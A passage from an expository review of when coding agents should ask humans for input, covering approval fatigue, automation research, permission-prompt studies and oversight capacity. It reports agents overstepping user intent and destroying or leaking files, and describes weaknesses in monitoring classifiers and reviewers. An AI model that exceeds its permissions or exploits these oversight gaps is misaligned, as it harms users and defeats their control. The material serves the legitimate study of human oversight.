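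The evidence is thin, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each condition once, with simulated developers, and have not yet run a user study. The learned weights also raise some doubt, because in a separate exercise the weight on risky types of change moved in the opposite direction to the one implied by the paper's explanation of the signs. It moved towards automatic approval when Hedwig learned from a simulated developer who refused such changes, and towards asking when the developer was permissive. Other weights may have compensated, since Hedwig did ask the cautious developer more questions.

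A deeper problem with learning from approvals is that a developer who approves changes without reading them looks the same as one who has checked them and found them sound. Hedwig records how carefully the developer reviews a change, which may help. But if developers tire of its questions and start approving changes without reading them, Hedwig will learn to ask less often, even if the code hasn't improved.

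Hedwig would probably not catch the date bug either. It asks before reading a file for the first time, which involves the developer at the first stage. But it asks for permission to read the specification, and the developer would naturally agree, having no reason at that point to consider whether the specification is true.

### Can an agent estimate its own error rate?

All these schemes need a probability, but the agent is poorly equipped to estimate it, because it needs to ask mainly when it doesn't know which of its documents are false.

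*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows how the problem arises. Its method uses the chance that the user will correct the agent's answer. To save computation, it sets this chance to one minus the probability the agent gives its most likely hypothesis about what the user wants. A confident agent therefore assumes the user is probably satisfied.

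The same shortcut can be applied to the date bug. Before the agent opens the specification, it might give local time a 55 per cent chance of being right, so p is 45 per cent and a question is clearly worthwhile. After reading the specification, it is 99 per cent sure, so p falls to 1 per cent. The expected gain at a 40 per cent chance of noticing is then 0.24 minutes, and the agent carries on without asking. The false document has caused the error and also prevented the question that might have exposed it. Hedwig is open to the same problem because the model's stated confidence is one of its 13 features. The classifier learned to give that confidence more influence towards approval for all three simulated developers in Hedwig's weight exercise.

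A second model that checks the first has the same problem if it reads the same specification. The deciding fact may exist only in a developer's memory, and Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply information missing from its input.

The harness could count errors instead. Suppose that 4 of the last 200 documents were wrong. The estimate is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, which includes the example's break-even point of 2.1 per cent. Small errors in p lose little time when the choice is close. If the true rate is 1 per cent, asking unnecessarily wastes about a quarter of a minute, and if it is 5 per cent, not asking loses 0.7 minutes. Scerri and colleagues also found that small changes to Friday's settings made little difference around the values they used, though some other values led to abrupt changes in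 its plans.

Such a count has a bias it can't correct, because it includes only the errors that someone found. If an outdated specification caused a defect that nobody noticed, the count treats the specification as correct. The estimated error rate will therefore be too low, and the agent will ask the human too rarely.

Some rules for when to ask don't rely on the model's estimates. Electric Elves lets users forbid particular actions in particular situations, and some users banned their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. A developer could have the harness stop and ask whenever the agent opens a document older than the code it describes. Such a rule will sometimes interrupt the user unnecessarily, but it applies however confident the model is.

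Another solution is to make the check so quick that a precise estimate hardly matters. If the harness shows the names of the documents behind a change and the user glances at them for five seconds, the check is worth the time at a 2 per cent error rate as long as the user notices at least 7 per cent of the errors. The technology officer who wanted to see file names in the first three seconds was taking much the same approach. But a list of names doesn't require an answer, and a user who is busy with something else may not look at it.

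## When handing control to a human helps and when it hurts

The rule for when to ask assumes that a human has a fixed chance of noticing an error. Experiments on automation suggest that this chance depends partly on what the person was doing before being asked. Someone who has been making decisions is better able to answer than someone who has been watching a machine make them.

### Taking over from a machine

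Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. But even a skilled operator may be out of practice after a long period of watching, and the takeover comes when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than usual.

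The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists more of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information.

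Checking the machine is also difficult because the plant's owners installed it to make these decisions faster or better than a person can. The person therefore can't follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct, so Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously. The passing tests hide the date bug in much the same way.

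*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier research, not an experiment, and coding agents are easier to pause than process plants. A developer can usually pause an agent with little disruption and spend 20 minutes reading before deciding anything, which an aircraft crew can't do in flight, but the developer first has to realise that there is a reason to pause.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and studied how people took over after it failed. People with lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was going on, made slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had over the automated task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they went from actively processing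 information to passively receiving it.

Watching file names scroll past in a context display gives a developer information, but it may not prepare them to take over.

### Eighteen experiments on more and less automation

A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage of the work or covered later stages. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysis ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when more automation always went with a lower score, to +1, when it always went with a higher one.

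| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but made people worse at taking over when the automation failed. These figures show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. The workload results are the least consistent. With more automation, people reported less work in six experiments, no difference in four and more work in two. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested levels between fully manual and fully automatic control.

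The harm seemed to grow when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, the second and third of the four stages of automated work. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second average is fragile because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The boundary also came from searching existing results for patterns, so it needs a separate test.

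None of these experiments involved software development, so applying their results to context inspection is an inference. A coding agent handles all four stages, which puts it well past the boundary, so its user will probably be poorly prepared to take over. Reading the context brings the user back into only the first stage. The meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in choosing actions when their ability to take over matters, and displaying the context doesn't do that by itself. Editing might do more, because choosing which documents the agent may rely on is a decision about the work.

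The inference may even be too optimistic. In the takeover tests, the automation broke down completely, and the operator had to do the task by hand. But an agent with an outdated specification keeps working and reports success, so its user has to discover the failure before responding to it.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A handover can also make a decision worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, so a g of 0.5 is a difference of half the typical spread between results.

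On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows the split particularly well, because it used the same design, the same kind of participants and an AI of equal accuracy for different tasks:

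| Correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. This hypothesis fits the design of the experiments, since a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

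The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a loss when choosing from fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when creating something (g = 0.19), although the gain by itself could be due to chance. Writing code is closer to creation, but deciding whether to keep a document in the context is a choice between options, the kind of task where pairs did badly.

Most of these systems were not generative AI, and none were recent coding agents. A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same overall result. It used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI up to 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments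 made this gap smaller but did not remove it (g = −0.20).

The automated method could introduce errors, although a second model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found none wrong. Peer review takes time, so many of the AI systems in these papers are probably well behind current ones. As agents improve, human involvement will presumably make the result worse on more tasks.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI may help. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided work may also have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments in which the researchers assigned the parts in advance, too few to establish whether dividing the work helps.

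For the date bug, this suggests asking who is better at each decision. The agent may well write better date code than the developer, but a developer who remembers the move to UTC can better judge whether the specification is still current, so that decision is worth handing over. If the developer also rewrites the agent's code, the result could easily get worse.

### Letting people edit an agent's plan

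*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the closest experiment to context editing. An agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent works from the text of the plan, so changing the plan is much like editing the agent's context.

The 248 participants, recruited online, each did six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a repair. He and colleagues divided them into four groups. The first group let the agent plan and act alone. The second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third could not edit the plan but supervised its execution, and could approve each action, give feedback on it or specify a different one. The fourth could do both. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

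Three of the agent's plans were correct, and three had flaws. The table shows how often the agent reached the correct result on three of the tasks and on all six together:

| Task | Agent alone | User supervises | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
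| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. Editing was the only way to fix this, and a few people fixed it by splitting the step. In the alarm task, there was nothing to fix, and editing caused errors.

For the trip, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised each action could compare the itinerary with the request and correct it, which roughly quadrupled the success rate. More than three quarters of the supervised trips still ended wrongly.

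Across the six tasks, editing improved one of the three flawed plans, made another worse and had no clear effect on the third. It lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined.

Whether editing pays therefore depends on how often there is something to fix. As a rough illustration, suppose that editing always raises the success rate by 10 percentage points when the plan is flawed and lowers it by 20 when the plan is correct, as it did for the currency exchanges and the alarms. If f is the share of flawed plans, editing helps on average only when

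10f > 20(1 − f),

that is, when more than two thirds of the plans are flawed. Other tasks would give a different threshold. But if only 2 per cent of the documents an agent reads are wrong, as in the earlier example, inviting people to prune the context freely would probably do more harm than good. They need a specific reason to suspect a document.

Involvement also did not make people's trust more accurate. Among those who could not edit, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted each of the flawed plans. Across all six plans, people in every group judged correctly about half the time. Half of the plans were flawed, so people who trusted nearly all of them would be right about that often. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

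People who took part in planning or execution were less confident about that stage and found parts of the work more demanding. They were no better at judging which plans to trust, so their lower confidence did not help them identify the flawed ones.

The study may underestimate what a developer could do. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model, and a third of the correct plans still led to wrong results. The participants had no special knowledge of the tasks and couldn't return to the plan once execution began. A developer usually knows the project, and a good context editor would let them use that knowledge at any point.

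### The cost of coming back to a task

Answering takes time even when the person would decide correctly. The half minute allowed for a question about a document in the earlier example is enough if the developer is already following the agent. A developer working on something else has to put that work aside, recall what the agent is doing, answer, and then find their place again.

Bainbridge's plant operators needed a quarter of an hour or more to fully understand the state of the plant. A question about one document should take much less time, but even a few minutes can outweigh the benefit of asking. Suppose that 10 per cent of documents with a suspicious history are wrong, that each wrong one wastes an hour and that the developer notices 90 per cent of the errors. Each question then saves an expected 0.10 × 0.90 × 60 = 5.4 minutes. If switching tasks and answering take six minutes in all,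 asking takes more time than it saves, even though the developer notices most of the errors.

Supervision can add work without replacing any. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A developer who rereads every source file to verify the agent's reading would likewise be doing the agent's work as well as checking it.

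An agent can make these interruptions less disruptive by asking questions that make sense without knowledge of its current step. A developer can answer "Are stored dates still in UTC?" from memory, but to answer "Should I convert before grouping?" they have to work out what the agent is converting and why. If the agent has other work to do, it can also hold its question until the developer next returns, when asking will hardly interrupt them.

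### Whether agent use wears down the ability to oversee

People might also become worse at oversight the longer they use agents. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is already happening, and summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper includes no new experiment.

The argument is that an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them, so its users fall back on quick signs of quality, such as fluent writing or passing tests. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice in the skills they need to judge it. And if developers train agents on user approvals, treating a tired user's quick approval as a sign of good work, they could teach agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that get even less scrutiny.

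The first part, that people oversee poorly while they are using an agent, has the strongest evidence, and there are good grounds for believing it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the experiment by Endsley and Kiris and on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The experienced developers in those interviews took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, which Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss, were similarly trusting.

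The evidence that this use also causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) after exposure to AI. The study was observational, so something other than AI might explain any change in their performance. A second study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from checking someone else's work. For coding agents, much of the evidence on boredom and inattention comes from blog and forum posts. The paper describes no study that followed developers over months and measured whether they caught fewer defects.

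The feedback loop is a plausible risk, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as one. Hedwig, which learns from developers' approvals, has a small-scale version of it. It is unknown whether the same thing happens when companies train large models.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while with an agent the user has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect oversight to be harder, but it isn't evidence that users get worse at it.

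Context inspection depends heavily on knowing the project. The developer in the date bug recognises the false sentence because they remember the move to UTC, perhaps from doing it themselves. If an agent had made that change while the developer approved its patches, nobody might remember it, even if the developer's programming skills hadn't declined. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plants whose operators had learned the job by hand, since later generations would not have that experience.

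Mitchell and colleagues list remedies that include regular work without AI and having users write down their own view before they see the agent's. The second would suit the date bug well. If the harness displays the question "What time zone do stored dates use?" without showing the specification, the developer has to answer from their own knowledge, and the harness can then compare the answer with the specification. A developer who sees the specification first may simply agree with it.

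Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the user catches them. Bainbridge warned against raising a machine's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors, announcing them in advance and removing them automatically afterwards would probably avoid most of that harm. It would also measure the share of errors developers notice, which is the only input to the rule for asking that they can't easily estimate themselves.

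### Conditions for a useful handover

The results of these experiments differ mainly in what the person knew and whether there was anything to correct:

| Condition | Where a person's involvement helped | Where it hurt or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges better | Identifying birds, where people beat the AI | Spotting fake reviews, where the AI beat people |
| Whether something is wrong | The plan for the currency exchanges | The plan for the alarms |
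| What the person can check against | A trip itinerary, compared with the request | Flawed plans that looked reasonable, which most people trusted |
| Involvement before the handover | Navigation with more control of the task | Navigation with less control, followed by a failure |

The first two conditions favour asking only about suspect documents, such as those older than the code they describe, and asking a developer who worked on that code. The third favours asking about something the developer already knows, such as the time zone, rather than whether a document or plan looks right.

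The last condition is harder to meet because developers use agents to save time, and a developer who stays involved enough to take over easily saves less of it. Asking the developer for short, well-chosen decisions about what the agent may rely on could be a workable compromise, but only if the developer still considers each one carefully after the first few dozen.

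## How repeated checking wears down attention

Every check on an agent uses the same limited attention, whether the person is reviewing a document in the context, a proposed command or a finished patch. Reading speed limits how much a person can check, but in practice people check far less than that, and they tend to do the fiftieth check less carefully than the first.

### How long a context takes to read

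*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. On average, adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. The table applies the average to the date bug and to two sizes of context window.

| Text | Tokens | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outdated specification | 3,000 | 2,250 | 9 minutes |
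| Everything in the date bug's context | 60,000 | 45,000 | 3.2 hours |
| A full window of 200,000 tokens | 200,000 | 150,000 | 10.5 hours |
| A full window of a million tokens | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 52.5 hours |

Someone who reads 300 words a minute would need more than eight hours to read the 200,000 tokens. Scanning for a particular word is faster, at about 650 words a minute by one estimate that Brysbaert quotes, but would still take nearly four hours. A computer search for "local time" would find the false sentence in the specification at once, but only someone who already suspected the time zone would search for that phrase.

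Code takes longer to read than prose. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students between three and a half and six minutes to understand about 70 lines of Java, or 12 to 20 lines a minute. If a line holds ten tokens, the source files in the date bug come to 2,500 lines. Reading them at that pace would take two to three and a half hours, compared with 80 minutes at the speed of prose. These rates come from time limits, not measured reading speeds, and a developer who knows the code will be quicker.

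The agent also adds text faster than anyone can read it. A person reads about 320 tokens a minute. The agent can open the four source files in Anthropic's sample session in seconds, but they contain 6,900 tokens, which would take a person more than 20 minutes to read.

Nobody can inspect the whole context, so either the user or the harness has to select what to check. If the harness selects, it will repeatedly ask the user to judge small items, much as approval prompts do. There is now a good deal of evidence on how people respond to approval prompts.

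### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That article announced that, by default, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would no longer ask the user about each action. Anthropic interpreted the approval rate as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex.

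The approval rate alone can't show that repeated checking wears down attention. Suppose that 3 per cent of the actions an agent proposes deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent, but so would someone who reads nothing and refuses three prompts in every hundred at random, and that person would catch only 3 per cent of the bad actions. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent doesn't prove growing fatigue either, because better models propose fewer bad actions, and users' standing rules affect which actions still lead to a prompt.

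The August article also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. So they do push back when they have something substantial to judge, though rejecting a plan may simply be a way to ask for a better one. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users had decided that answering those prompts was not worth the trouble.

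### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

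The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so they may account for part of the drop. The low refusal rate at the start matters more than the drop, because even without fatigue the testers would have approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

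However, the testers had little reason to care, because they worked in an environment set up for the study, where nothing of theirs was at risk. A developer whose own database could be deleted by a single command would probably do better than 13.6 per cent, although nobody knows by how much.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Flagged sessions are also a poor guide to how often harm occurs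 in all sessions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent and ran or paid for the tests, and in the same article it advertises that auto mode lets Claude work for longer and that team and enterprise users who adopted it ship about 25 per cent more code changes. The planted commands were also the kind that the classifier is meant to stop. The March article used a harder test, with 52 real cases in which an agent at Anthropic had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier at that time missed 17 per cent of them, and Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

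The classifier is probably better at spotting obviously dangerous commands than a user who approves prompts out of habit, but it would not help with the date bug. As Anthropic described the design in March, edits to files inside the project go ahead without a classifier check. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the output of those calls, so that hostile text in a file cannot influence it. The specification would therefore never reach it. Auto mode can spare users many prompts, but somebody still has to spend part of the time saved checking what the agent has read.

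### How habits change with experience

Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to stepping in occasionally. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, compared users by how many sessions they had completed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main figures:

| | New users | Experienced users |
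|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

The first row reaches 40 per cent at roughly 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may just be people changing the settings to suit themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with.

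Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. This is close to editing the context, so it is encouraging that people do it in ordinary work. But a user has to notice a problem before interrupting, and even experienced users left more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. The figures don't show how many of those turns needed a correction.

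Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7 per cent) said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default (some gave more than one answer). A third also said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate because people were describing themselves. One interviewee explained why skipping prompts was attractive: "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that if asked to deliver within three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

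About three quarters of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible when the danger lies in the action, but it works badly with a false document, because people worry least about requests to open a file. Ninety-eight per cent were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and only 26 per cent said that they watched which files the agent read. The agent could therefore open the outdated specification without most of these users noticing.

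Showing more of the agent's reasoning would not necessarily help, since 42 per cent said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing it because they were short of time, they were tired, or there was too much of it. Salerno and colleagues also warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may come from habit or a deadline. Hedwig's way of learning from approvals is open to this mistake.

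Setting rules in advance doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan (not the VibeTrace study) in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants' own rules stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to answer prompts, and most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person approved them.

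### When the prompt tells the user too little

Reviews can fail for reasons other than inattention. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from GitHub issue pages. The researchers labelled the causes of the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

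User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, so closer reading would not have helped. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent execute whatever that script contains. A request to read the outdated specification also gives the user too little information.

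Collections like this can't show how often prompts fail, since people report lost files and not the many prompts that worked. Harness failures contributed to 218 reports and model mistakes to 168, with many reports in more than one group, so users were not the main problem. In 28 reports, the agent broke an instruction that compaction had removed from its context.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval less often and showing them more. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together at the end and accepts them. It interrupts mainly for access to sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interactions. Anthropic similarly introduced a sandbox that lets Claude Code write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default.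 InfoQ (2026) reported in July that this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.

Neither protects the user from a false document, but the same principle applies. The names of the documents the agent used for a change could appear once, with the change, instead of in a separate question each time the agent opens one. The user would see the names later, after the agent had written some code, but would also know what the agent had used each document for.

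### Why familiar warnings stop working

Part of the decline in attention is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. Habituation differs from tiredness, so a developer who comes back rested from lunch may still click through a familiar prompt without taking it in.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, studied habituation with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. Over three weeks, users became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings. A second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, also became less responsive, but much more slowly, and still heeded most warnings at the end. A summary by BYU Marriott School of Business, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), reports a 20 per cent benefit from slight changes in appearance.

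The study predates coding agents and lasted only three weeks, while developers use these agents for months. But unlike Anthropic's test, which had one session per person, it covers repeated exposure over days. Its findings also fit what the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said about caring less once the requests looked alike.

A harness could vary the appearance of its questions about documents in the same way. That would make people look at the questions, but not necessarily judge the documents well. Vance and colleagues measured whether people heeded a warning, whereas the right answer to a question about a document depends on the document. A developer who rejects more documents because the new design startles them will also reject more correct ones. Varying what the question requires seems more promising than varying its appearance. For example, a developer who has to type the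 time zone of the stored dates can't answer by habitually pressing the same key.

### The effort that users don't feel

Checking also takes effort when it is going well. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people solve three Python tasks with no AI or with one of three kinds of help from the same model: inline suggestions, a chat, or a structured form of prompting. AI help lowered the workload, sped up the work and produced more correct programs. Fan and colleagues measured the effort of checking and repairing the output with an index of verification load, based on failures, the time before the first compilation, repeated rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. This index partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

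The result suggests that an assistant can make each task easier while its user gradually tires from checking it. It doesn't prove that checking causes the fatigue, since tired people also pause more and make more mistakes, which would raise the index. The tasks were short, most of the exposure took place in one session, and the assistants had no access to a larger codebase.

White and colleagues measured effort more directly, in an experiment with 20 students. Each student wore a small motor that vibrated every few seconds and pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Slower presses mean the main task is taking up more attention. The students studied six pieces of Java code, three with Google's Gemini chatbot available, and then took a short quiz on each without the chatbot.

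| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower | (baseline) |
| Reaction time during the quiz, after the AI was gone | 6.9% slower | (baseline) |
| Average quiz score, out of 4 | 3.22 | 3.23 |

The students did not rate the work as harder with the AI, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on people to notice when they are tired and stop. The extra load also lasted into the quiz, so a check may reduce attention slightly even after it is over. Some students reported skimming the code or reading mostly the AI's explanation of it.

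The participants were novices with an extra chat window to manage, and we can't predict how many defects a professional will miss after four hours from an 11 per cent slower reaction to a buzzer. The quiz was also too easy to measure understanding well. The useful finding is that measured and felt effort didn't match. A harness could account for this by counting the questions it has asked instead of waiting for the user to complain.

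### When more alerts catch fewer errors

If attention runs down with use, each needless question makes the next one less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a model. A guard program gives every action that an agent proposes a risk score. It allows actions below a threshold and escalates the rest, which means that it sends them to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges an action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

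r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity (C) of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of a correct judgment falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50 per cent at the 50th and staying at 20 per cent from the 65th on.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the guard escalates too little, it lets some of them pass itself. If it escalates too much, they reach a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. Turan ran the model on 125 actions with risk scores from a language model:

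| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about every action was worse than asking about two thirds or three quarters of them. The high failure rates come partly from the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking and many were deliberately hard to judge.

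Turan simulated all the reviewers and says the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The model assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, and it includes no breaks in which a reviewer could recover. Turan also chose which actions to label as dangerous. When three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. The model therefore shows how extra oversight could backfire, but it doesn't establish how many prompts it would take for that to happen with real people.

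The same reasoning applies to alerts about the context. Suppose an agent reads 100 documents in a day. Ten of them are wrong, and these come up at random times. The harness ranks the documents by how suspicious they look, and the developer can check 25 of them.

| Alerts | Wrong documents among them | Wrong documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 most suspicious | 5 | 5.0 |
| The 25 most suspicious | 8 | 8.0 |
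| The 40 most suspicious | 9 | 8.5 |
| All 100 | 10 | 5.6 |

Raising the number of alerts from 40 to 100 includes one more wrong document but loses almost three. At half a minute each, the extra alerts also take 30 minutes. Even the step from 25 to 40 is doubtful, since it takes seven and a half more minutes and gains half a document.

All this depends on the ranking. If the harness chose 25 documents at random, they would include only two or three of the wrong ones, and the developer would catch more by going through all 100, even when tired. Fewer alerts are safer only if the harness has some way to rank the documents. Comparing a document's age with that of the code it describes would be a start.

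The other weak assumption is that a fresh reviewer notices every wrong document. Suppose the developer notices them only as often as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, at a rate of 17 per cent for the first 25 alerts that then falls steadily to 5 per cent by the 50th. The developer would then catch 1.4 of the ten wrong documents with 40 well-chosen alerts, and 0.9 with 100. Fewer alerts still do better, but more than eight of the ten errors get through either way. A developer who knows the project may recognise a false sentence far more often than a hired tester recognises a dangerous command. If not, most errors will get through whatever the limit on alerts.

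## What developers notice and miss when supervising agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers notice a silent defect in an agent's code. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python as intermediate, each completed six short tasks, with a coding agent writing one function per task. A brief listed all the requirements, and participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass checks before they could move on, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

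The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant received two correct functions, two that passed the checks but had a silent defect, and two that failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks.

They resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent (one task had no usable result). The rate depended heavily on the defect:

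| What the agent's code did wrong | Tasks in which participants fixed it |
|---|---|
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Kept a member's first-listed waitlist request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
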